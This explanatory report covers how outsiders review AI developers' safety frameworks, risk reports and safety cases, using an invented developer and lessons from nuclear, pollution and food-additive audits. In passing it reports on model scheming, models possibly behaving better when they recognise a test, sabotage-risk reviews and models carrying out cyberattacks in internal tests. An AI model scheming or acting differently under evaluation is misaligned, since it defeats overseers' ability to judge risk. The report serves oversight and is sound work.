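# Expert consultation and stakeholder review of AI developers' safety plans

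## What a safety plan contains and who reviews it

A safety plan explains how an AI developer keeps the risks of its systems acceptable. Most plans deal with catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or attack critical computer networks, or that speeds up AI research until its developers lose control of the result. An external review is a written judgement of a safety plan by people outside the company that wrote it. External review is needed because the company is arguing about its own product and has a financial stake in the answer, while most of the people a mistake would harm are outside the company.

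METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable ("frontier") AI models, proposed safety plans of this kind in 2023, and the developer Anthropic published the first that September. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more have signed since. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve developers that had done so as of September 2026. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. According to METR's online index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the other eight signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published nothing of the kind by late 2025. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

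### Frameworks, risk reports and safety cases

This section uses an invented developer, Larkfield, as an example to distinguish the kinds of document. Larkfield has built a new model, and the numbers in its plan are also invented.

A safety framework is a standing company policy that sets risk thresholds and commits the company to specific actions when a model reaches one. A threshold can be a number or a description. Larkfield uses a description. A model reaches the threshold if it can guide a person with an ordinary biology degree through making a germ that could cause a pandemic. Larkfield will release such a model only with safeguards that block this help. The framework also commits Larkfield to test every new model for this ability before release.

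Developers' frameworks include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and their contents vary considerably. In METR's comparison, all twelve companies promised some safeguards on released models, nine set capability thresholds, and eight stated conditions under which they would halt development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that frameworks also differ in how often companies test and how much margin they leave between a test result and the threshold. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, written for new legal requirements in California and the European Union, while keeping its Preparedness Framework.

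A risk report is a dated document in which a developer argues how large the risks of its current models are. Larkfield's, dated 1 March, concludes that the new model poses a very low risk of catastrophe, and gives three reasons:

- The model lacks the dangerous ability. In a trial, 30 novices who used it planned laboratory work no better than 30 who used a search engine.
- The safeguards work. A filter that screens every conversation stopped 98 of 100 attempts by hired testers to extract forbidden help.
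- Larkfield would notice misuse, because its staff examine every account that the filter flags within a day.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to a risk report every three to six months. Each report is to cover the threats considered, the test results for each model, the safeguards in place, the remaining risk, and why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. The August 2026 edition is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). One section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developer did not intend, and is structured much like Larkfield's. It has eight numbered claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, followed by a list of ways the analysis could be wrong.

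A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Larkfield's would put one claim at the top, that the model is safe enough to offer to the public on Larkfield's own website. The three reasons would go below that claim, and the trial, the testers' results and the staff records would go below the reasons. Laying out the argument this way shows a weakness that a reader of the risk report could easily miss. Larkfield's staff look only at accounts that the filter flags, so a person who gets past the filter unflagged also gets past the staff. The second and third reasons therefore largely depend on the same filter.

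*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines the logic of the safety case that Google DeepMind published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The safety case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer does not share. DeepMind's premise is that a model could do severe harm this way only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and enough awareness of its own situation to use that stealth. DeepMind then argues, from tests on stand-in tasks, that the model lacks at least one of these abilities. If the premise is right, this is enough to rule out severe harm from scheming, and DeepMind doesn't have to show that the model's goals are good. This cleverly simplifies the argument but makes it depend heavily on the premise.

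### What a reviewer may have to judge

Ask someone to "review Larkfield's safety plan" and they could reasonably go off and do any of three different jobs.

Reviewers could ask whether the promises are good enough, such as why Larkfield draws its line at one person with a biology degree rather than a team of five experts. The answer depends partly on facts and partly on how much risk people ought to accept, which no test can settle. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy, for example, committed the company to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The current version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that the world may be less safe if a careful developer stops while others carry on. Reviewers who agree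 on the measurements could still disagree about whether this justifies the change or is a retreat from the earlier commitment.

Reviewers could also ask whether the evidence supports the claimed level of risk. If the claim is that the risk is "very low", one trial with sixty novices may be too small to detect a modest benefit from the model, and the hired testers may have been less inventive than a determined attacker. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its verdict of very low risk. A reviewer can also accept a conclusion but fault the argument for it. In its review of an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but found several of the supporting claims weak. One worry was that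 the model might recognise when it was being tested and behave better.

The remaining task is to check whether the company did what it promised, such as whether Larkfield's filter was on for every account. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against bioweapons help had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Outsiders learned this from the company and could not have found it by reading the earlier plan. Anthropic's policy provides for a roughly yearly outside check of this kind, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A clean result would not show that the models are safe, because the promises themselves may be too weak.

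It also helps to know which version of a commitment was in force. Zhu traced 710 commitments through successive versions of the frameworks. The developers' own accounts of their revisions did not identify 64 per cent of the material changes on a strict standard, or 30 per cent on a lenient one. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The exact percentages are uncertain because an AI system did the first pass of the coding and no second person coded independently. The direction of the omissions seems more reliable. In seven of eight comparisons, developers were more likely to leave a weakening unmentioned than a strengthening.

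### Who does the reviewing

Reviews take six main forms, which differ in who asks for them and, above all, in what the reviewers get to see.

- In a commissioned external review, the developer asks an outside organisation to judge a safety plan, usually for publication. The reviewers see what the developer agrees to show them. That may be a risk report without its redactions (the passages removed from the published version), or a good deal of internal data too.
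- An expert panel is a group of specialists whom a company or government calls together for advice. Its members see whatever the convener puts in front of them. OpenAI planned one in December 2025, a "Frontier Risk Council" of security practitioners, as Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*, reported.
- A public scorecard is a published set of grades for several companies on the same list of criteria. Research groups and advocacy nonprofits produce scorecards on their own initiative, largely from public documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for instance, grades twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria.
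- An audit checks a company's claims and practices against a standard. The company normally commissions it, sometimes because a law or an accord calls for one. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reserve the term for work with deep, secure access to non-public information, such as training processes, governance records and interviews with staff.
- In a public consultation, a regulator or a company publishes a draft and invites comments from anyone before settling the text. Commenters see the draft and whatever the publisher chooses to attach.
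- Nobody commissions unsolicited criticism. Bloggers, academics and campaigners write it, mostly from the public version. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worked through the August 2026 report at length, including an episode in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources.

Reviewers' access varies widely even among commissioned reviews, and even for a single document. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), working for METR, used only the internal text of Anthropic's August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers another part of the same report, Anthropic also supplied extensive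 internal data. The six DeepMind reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on a full structured review, working almost entirely from published documents. DeepMind clarified its main claim at the start and had the chance to comment on a draft near the end.

### Why the job is hard

Reviewers have very little to check their judgements against, because the worst outcomes in these plans have not happened. For example, if the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 1,000, the chance of ten years without one would be about 99 per cent. If the yearly chance were 1 in 100, it would be about 90 per cent. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore barely help anyone choose between the two estimates, although one is ten times the other. A verbal estimate such as "very low" is even harder to score, because no series of events would clearly refute it.

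Much of the evidence has to come from smaller incidents. Anthropic raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low" in August 2026 after its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests, SiliconANGLE reported. Periods without major incidents also provide some evidence. In its Opus 4.6 review, METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such a period is decent evidence against harms that would show up often and quickly, but much weaker evidence against rare harms or sabotage that takes a year to surface.

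Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives a METR team access similar to an employee's. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public has to take much of the reasoning on trust.

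Reviewing a safety plan is harder without inside access. The team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case could not tell whether the company had used it in deciding to release the model, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the case either, so the reviewers defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. Brundage and colleagues add that outsiders can rarely tell from public documents whether a company softened or withheld bad results.

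The models and policies under review also keep changing. Anthropic's August report covered its models as of 15 July 2026. METR's review of the section on automated research came out on 5 November, sixteen weeks after that date. By then METR had published an evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic put five versions of its framework into effect between February and July 2026, and in August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

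This affects arguments from inability most. The DeepMind reviewers point out that situational awareness, and some of the skills behind stealth, also make a model more useful, so the developer is building abilities that its safety case depends on the model lacking. Larkfield has the same problem, since a model that teaches biology better is a better product. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want every finding to include its assumptions and to lapse when one of them fails. Reviewers of Larkfield's plan would then have to specify the model version and filter settings, and their review would lapse once Larkfield made a significant change to either.

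## Setting the question and the level of acceptable risk

"Is Larkfield's plan safe?" is too vague for anyone to answer. One reviewer may be thinking of a single death and another of a pandemic, and they could argue for weeks without disagreeing about a fact. Whoever runs the review therefore has to break the question up before the reviewers start work. For Larkfield, whose figures are again invented, the questions might be these:

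- What harm is at issue? Here it is an outbreak that kills at least 10,000 people, started by someone who had the model's help.
- Which system, and for how long? The review covers the model in the March report, with its current filter, for one year.
- How large a chance of that harm is acceptable, and who decided? Larkfield has set its own limit at 1 in 1,000 a year.
- How large does Larkfield think the chance is? Its report said only "very low". When pressed, the company says it means 1 in 10,000 a year.
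- What measurement would show that the chance had risen above the limit?
- How likely is it that Larkfield's argument is wrong?

Experts can help with most of these questions, but the acceptable level of risk depends on what the public will tolerate. Older industries have long dealt with both kinds of question. Nuclear power is an especially useful example because the American regulator published a risk estimate, asked outsiders to review it, and then had to say publicly which parts it still trusted.

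### Estimating an accident that has not happened

In the early 1970s, no commercial reactor in the United States had ever had an accident with a significant release of radioactivity, so nobody could estimate the risk from past accidents. The Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear power, still wanted a numerical estimate. It asked Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a study, which took three years and cost about four million dollars. The resulting *Reactor Safety Study* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1975), often called WASH-1400, pioneered the use of probabilistic risk assessment in reactor safety. This method estimates the chance of a rare accident from the chances of the smaller failures that would have to happen first.

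Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and works forwards through what could happen next, such as whether the emergency cooling starts and, if not, whether the containment building holds. A fault tree starts with an unwanted result, such as emergency cooling that doesn't start, and works backwards to the pumps, valves and human mistakes that could cause it. Engineers have failure records for pumps and valves even when they have none for meltdowns. If the cooling stops only when two pumps both fail, and each fails 1 time in 100, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000, provided the failures are independent.

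The team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 a year for the hundred reactors expected by 1980. It expected most melts to kill nobody. It put the chance that an accident at any of the hundred would kill 1,000 people or more at 1 in a million a year, about the same as for a meteor striking an American city. The team thought its probabilities could be about five times too high or too low. It left the judgement of whether the risk was acceptable to "a broader segment of society".

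Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the regulator appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. It included past critics of the study, past defenders and people who had not been involved. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) upheld the method and called for its wider use. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. The study had ignored operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, which made reactors look more dangerous than they were. It had also dealt poorly with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards at once, and that made reactors look safer. But the group was sure that the study had "greatly understated" its margins of error, because the data were sparse and some of the statistical methods were wrong.

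Common-cause failure is also the weak point in Larkfield's plan, because the staff checks depend on the filter. Suppose staff would overlook 1 in 20 of the dangerous accounts they examined. Multiplying that by the filter's miss rate of 2 in 100 suggests that 1 attempt in 1,000 gets past both. The correct figure is 2 in 100, twenty times higher, because the staff checks catch none of the attempts the filter misses.

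Operating experience could not settle the argument about reactors. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a meltdown. If the true rate had been 1 in 100 per reactor per year, two hundred times the study's estimate, there would still have been a 5 per cent chance of no meltdowns in that time. One member of the group, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the study's method could ever give high confidence that the risk was far below the level that experience alone could establish.

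The group also criticised how the study presented its results. Outsiders could hardly follow a calculation from start to finish, which had made peer review very difficult. The Executive Summary, the only part most policymakers read, did not emphasise the uncertainty enough.

Four months later, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) accepted these findings. It withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall accident risk reliable. Its staff could send out the study only with the Lewis report attached. They could still use the method to compare designs and rank accidents by importance, and the commission supported its wider use where the data were good enough. The power industry was less persuaded. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study's figures were probably too pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by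 a factor of less than four.

Two months after the commission's decision, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It involved a small loss of coolant and operator error, both of which the study had identified as important causes of meltdowns. In *The Reactor Safety Study*, Nuclear Regulatory Commission historian Thomas Wellock recounts that the 1979 decision had reduced the staff's interest in the method and that the accident revived it. The study's ranking of dangers had proved useful even though nobody could vouch for its estimate of the total risk. Likewise, a reviewer of an AI safety plan may have some confidence about which safeguard matters most but little confidence in the overall probability of harm.

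### Risk matrices

Many organisations avoid such calculations by using a risk matrix, a grid of probability against severity in which each cell has a rating or a colour, usually from green for acceptable to red for unacceptable. Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a matrix can give the higher rating to the smaller risk.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, in which one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both leaks arguably get the top rating for frequency. The one-ounce spill is rated negligible in severity and a medium risk overall, while the ten-pound spill is rated a high risk. Yet the small spills add up to 840 ounces a week, or about 52 pounds, five times as much fuel as the other leak.

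The ranking can also fail systematically. For example, a grid might have four cells, with probability and severity both running from 0 to 1 and each divided at 0.5. A hazard is rated low if it falls in the lower half of both scales, high if in the upper half of both, and medium otherwise. The size of the risk is probability times severity.

| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Size of risk | Rating |
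|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| B | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |
| C | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.035 | Medium |

Hazard A is four times as large as either of the others but has the lowest rating. In each row, probability and severity add up to 0.75. Among hazards with that sum, every "low" one is larger than every "medium" one, so choosing between a low and a medium at random would be better than following the ratings. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" when, as here, the more severe hazards are less probable. This pattern is common because small mishaps usually happen more often than disasters.

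This happens because a line through all hazards of equal risk curves downwards from left to right, since a more severe hazard must be less probable to pose the same risk. The borders between cells are vertical or horizontal, so the curve crosses the border wherever two ratings meet, leaving some larger risks on the side with the lower rating.

Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's three conditions for a usable risk matrix. Every red risk must be larger than every green one, a steadily growing risk must never jump straight from green to red, and risks of equal size must share a colour at the two extremes. A three-by-three grid in three colours meets these conditions only if the left column and bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the rest is yellow. Even this grid misplaces risks in the middle. With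 each side divided into thirds, a hazard with a probability of 0.9 and a severity of 0.3 is green, although it is larger than a yellow hazard with 0.4 for both. JPT's *Risk management*, on the oil industry, found that most of the papers it examined had coloured their matrices inconsistently.

A risk matrix with well-chosen colours can separate the worst risks from the mildest, but it doesn't reliably rank the risks in between. Reviewers who find a matrix in a safety plan should ask for the probability and severity behind each cell.

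### From a tolerance to thresholds

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) adapt risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. They start with a risk tolerance, the largest risk that the decision-maker will accept, stated as a probability and a severity over a period of time. In aviation, the American regulator requires that catastrophic failures happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Where nobody can quantify the severity, Campos and colleagues would accept a description of the event and a limit on its probability, such as at most a 10 per cent chance a year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

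Staff can't directly measure a model's yearly probability of causing harm, so the developer has to express its risk tolerance in terms of things they can measure. The framework uses a key risk indicator, usually a score on a test of some ability, as a proxy for the danger, and a key control indicator as a proxy for how well the safeguards work. An if-then rule requires the control indicator to reach its threshold if the risk indicator reaches its own. In Campos and colleagues' fictional example, a model that scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, must have a specified level of security, so that the chance of causing $500 million in damage stays below 1 per cent a year. If the developer can't meet the control threshold, it has to stop development until it can.

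Larkfield might derive such a rule as follows. Its risk indicator is the share of novices who can plan the dangerous laboratory work with the model's help, and the threshold is one half. Suppose that, once the model reaches this threshold, twenty people a year would seriously try to start an outbreak, and each would have a 1 in 20 chance of success if the model helped freely. There would then be an average of one outbreak a year. To stay within Larkfield's limit of 1 in 1,000, the safeguards would have to stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts.

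The filter stopped 98 of 100 attempts in testing. At that rate the chance of an outbreak would be about 2 per cent a year, twenty times the limit, even if everyone the filter stopped gave up immediately. A perfect result in 100 attempts still wouldn't have shown that the filter was good enough. For the testers to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 attempt in 1,000 gets through, the filter would have to stop about 3,000 in a row. Larkfield can reply that its model is still below the ability threshold, so the stricter control isn't due yet. The plan then depends almost entirely on a trial with sixty novices, so the reviewers should spend most of their time on that trial.

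Fixing any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determines the third. Campos and colleagues note that developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks. In practice, a developer can most easily vary how capable it lets the model become.

The weak part of the framework is the calculation that links the thresholds to the tolerance. A real plan would have to get figures like my twenty attackers and their 1 in 20 chance from experts and data.

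Campos and colleagues concede that such links are difficult to establish with current methods. Their framework still helps a reviewer see exactly which numbers a developer would need but has not supplied.

Most developers have not taken even the first step, defining a risk tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, whose criteria follow the Campos framework, gave every company less than 25 per cent for this. The companies' thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. The evaluation and the Campos framework share several authors, so the low marks partly show how far the companies are from one group's idea of good practice. But readers can easily check the companies' documents for the undefined words.

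Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, as they do in aviation. Until then, they want each company to state its own limit, consult the public about it and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. If a company states no limit, its choice of safeguards still implies one, but outsiders can't see what it is or notice when it loosens.

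### Absolute and marginal risk

Larkfield's limit applies to Larkfield alone. If ten developers each imposed a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, the public would face a total of about 1 in 100. This raises the question of whether to judge a company by its absolute risk (the whole chance of harm from its systems) or its marginal risk (what it adds to the risk competitors already impose).

Suppose a competitor already sells an equally capable model with a weaker filter. Most attackers would choose that one, and some of those who used Larkfield's model would have managed just as well with the competitor's. Larkfield's absolute risk might then be 1 in 1,000 and its marginal risk 1 in 50,000.

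The case for the marginal standard is that it measures what the company's decision would change. If Larkfield withdrew its model, the attackers would go elsewhere, the public would be barely safer, and Larkfield's customers would lose a useful product. Anthropic adds that if a careful developer stopped, it would lose its ability to do safety research, and the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

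But every developer can make the same argument. Once one company has released a dangerous model, a second can truthfully say that its own model adds little risk, and so can a third. Each can then drop an expensive safeguard because attackers have alternatives. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. Applying the marginal standard also requires information about rivals' models and safeguards that a developer may not have.

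An absolute limit on risk doesn't loosen when a competitor behaves badly, and it can be compared with the limits in aviation or nuclear power. It also matches the concerns of the people at risk, who have little reason to care whose model caused an outbreak. Its weakness is that no company controls the total risk. If only the most careful developer obeyed a strict limit, that developer could be driven out of the market while the danger stayed much the same.

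Anthropic's policy uses both measures. The company promises to acknowledge when the absolute risk from its models is significant, even if their marginal contribution is small. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on a marginal argument to go ahead, it must also publish:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, and how the comparison affected its assessment
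- the benefits of continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

If the marginal argument plays a major role in a risk report, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body, must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to delay development if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, since the argument about competitors would no longer apply.

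This division of labour is reasonable as long as reviewers hold the company to it. A small marginal risk may be a good reason to release a model, but it doesn't justify describing the absolute risk as low. Reviewers should ask for both figures and check which one supports the conclusion.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

Larkfield's estimate of 1 in 10,000 is well below its limit of 1 in 1,000, but the estimate assumes that Larkfield's argument is sound. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to allow for the chance that an argument is flawed.

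Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen either with a sound argument or with a flawed one, and these cases don't overlap, so their probabilities add up:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Applying this to each term gives the formula:

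P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The upright bar means "given". Larkfield has supplied only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe given that its argument is sound. Suppose that there is a 5 per cent chance of a serious flaw, such as a trial that failed to detect the dangerous ability. If the model does have that ability, the earlier calculation put the risk at about 2 per cent a year with the filter working as it did in testing. Then:

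P(X) = (0.0001 × 0.95) + (0.02 × 0.05) = 0.000095 + 0.001 = 0.001095

The total is about 0.11 per cent, eleven times Larkfield's claim and slightly above its limit. More than nine tenths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Refining the 1 in 10,000 figure would therefore achieve very little, and the reviewers would do better to look for flaws.

The possibility of a flaw in the argument matters more as the claimed risk gets smaller. Ord and colleagues consider a report that estimates the risk at one in a billion. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also 1 in 1,000, the total risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when discussing the danger of black holes from the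 Large Hadron Collider. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence on its own.

General error rates are one starting point for the 5 per cent figure. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if every paper received the scrutiny given to those in leading journals. That is a lower bound on serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get roughly 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, and about 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample from two leading journals contained errors, mostly in rounding and copying. Such figures make 5 per cent plausible but do not establish it for any particular plan.

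The record of similar documents is more relevant. It includes METR's objection to Anthropic's February report and the months when some of Anthropic's filters were off. Two cases from one company can't give a reliable rate, but they give little reason to think 5 per cent is too harsh.

Reviewers can also calculate the figure from its parts. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model of the particular situation and its calculations. American physicists expected the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. For Larkfield, the theory might be that planning is the main obstacle for a novice, and the model might be that thirty volunteers behave like real attackers. If the reviewers are 99 per cent confident in the theory, 97 per cent in the model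 given the theory, and 99 per cent in the arithmetic, the chance that all three hold is 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.99, or about 95 per cent.

Whatever the method, the reviewers must agree on what counts as a flaw. If they count only serious flaws, they might put the chance of one at 5 per cent and the average risk given a flaw at 2 per cent, which makes the overall risk 0.1 per cent. If they also count minor mistakes, the chance of a flaw might rise to 50 per cent, but the average risk given a flaw would be much lower, perhaps 0.2 per cent, and the overall risk would still be 0.1 per cent. Combining the 50 per cent from the second definition with the 2 per cent from the first would make the risk look ten times as large.

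One objection to the formula is that a flaw could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than claimed, but this would reduce the total only slightly because the claimed risk is already very small. If a flaw in Larkfield's argument meant that the true risk was zero, the total would fall from 1 in 10,000 to 0.95 in 10,000. Flaws also don't always raise the risk. In one real case, an American particle collider operated for five years under a safety argument that relied on the Earth's survival so far, overlooking that nobody would have been alive to observe the outcome if it had been destroyed. When researchers corrected the argument, the estimated risk was still tiny.

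Another objection is that the formula might seem to forbid everything, because some chance of error always remains. Ord and colleagues answer that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that every argument fails. Suppose Larkfield had two independent arguments, each with a 5 per cent chance of a flaw and each enough alone to support the figure of 1 in 10,000. The chance that both were flawed would be 0.25 per cent, and the total risk would fall to about 1.5 in 10,000, well inside the limit. A trial in a real laboratory might supply the second argument if it showed that novices with perfect written instructions still failed at a harmless version of the work.

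## Choosing and paying the reviewers

Once Larkfield has its questions, the easiest way to get them answered is to pick a consultancy and agree a fee. Companies buy audits this way in finance, food safety and many other fields. But a consultancy that wants more work has a reason to go easy on Larkfield, which can hire a more agreeable one next year. It is hard to say how badly this distorts the findings, or whether changing who pays would help. The best evidence on both points comes from an experiment with pollution audits in India.

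### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to send the regulator a yearly audit by an outside firm, which measures their water and air pollution. Under the original scheme, the plant chose and paid the firm. The state's High Court, which set up the scheme, tried to keep auditors honest. They needed technical qualifications and new certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report.

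Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the auditors' pollution readings unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

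Together with the regulator, the researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and put a random half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the findings.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements. These visits were called back-checks.
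- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned more.

The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Near the end, the engineers made surprise visits to a sample of those plants too. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 7 per cent of the plants as above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

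Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors can't explain the change.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with the new rules, a cut that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28 per cent. Most of the cut came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for extreme offenders. It did use those penalties, cutting off water or electricity at about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. An honest report on Larkfield might change much less if nobody has the power to act on it.

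The experiment tested the four measures as one package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but that comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the measures depend on one another. If a central pool pays but the plant still chooses the auditor, auditors will compete for the plant's business by being lenient. Even if someone else chooses, the plant can pay the auditor on the side when nobody checks the audits. An AI scheme that copied only the central pool might not achieve a similar result.

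Gujarat adopted the reforms across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors to plants at random. The plants still pay for the audits, at a fixed price, but no longer choose the auditors.

Pollution is easier to check than a safety plan, because a second team can measure the same chimney ten days later. But a second team could still repeat a fifth of the attacks on Larkfield's filter, or mark the novices' laboratory plans again without knowing which group wrote them. Repeating the work would not test the judgement that sixty volunteers resemble real attackers, so the choice of reviewer matters more for questions like that.

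### Experts chosen by the company

Food law in the United States gives companies this choice. Under a 1958 amendment, a manufacturer may decide for itself that an additive is "generally recognized as safe" and need not tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food* (Neltner, Alger and colleagues, 2013) examined the 451 decisions that manufacturers voluntarily reported to the FDA between 1997 and 2012.

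| Who judged the additive safe | Share of decisions |
|---|---|
| An employee of the manufacturer | 22.4% |
| An employee of a consulting firm that the manufacturer chose | 13.3% |
| An expert panel that the manufacturer or its consultants chose | 64.3% |
| A standing panel that a third party chose | 0% |

The company or its consultants had picked every one of these expert panels, which weakens the case that a panel is more independent than an employee. They also kept picking the same people. Of the 216 people who served on at least one of the 290 panels, ten filled 43 per cent of the seats, and one sat on 128 panels.

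A critic quoted in NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are 'ubiquitous' in GRAS determinations, alleges study* replied that this person was a distinguished toxicologist and former journal editor, and that the researchers should be pleased he was involved. He may well have been the best person for the job. But a company might keep inviting the same professor because it wants sound advice or because it wants reliable approval, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

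Neltner and colleagues did not examine whether any of the decisions was wrong, and they say a conflict of interest doesn't prove bias. Their sample may make the industry look better than it is, because it leaves out an estimated 1,000 additives that manufacturers cleared without telling the agency. They doubt that a shortage of experts explains the repeat appointments, since one professional body alone had certified 1,200 food scientists. Ten years later, *Out of balance* (Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini, 2023) reported that the conflicts persisted.

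### Which ties matter most

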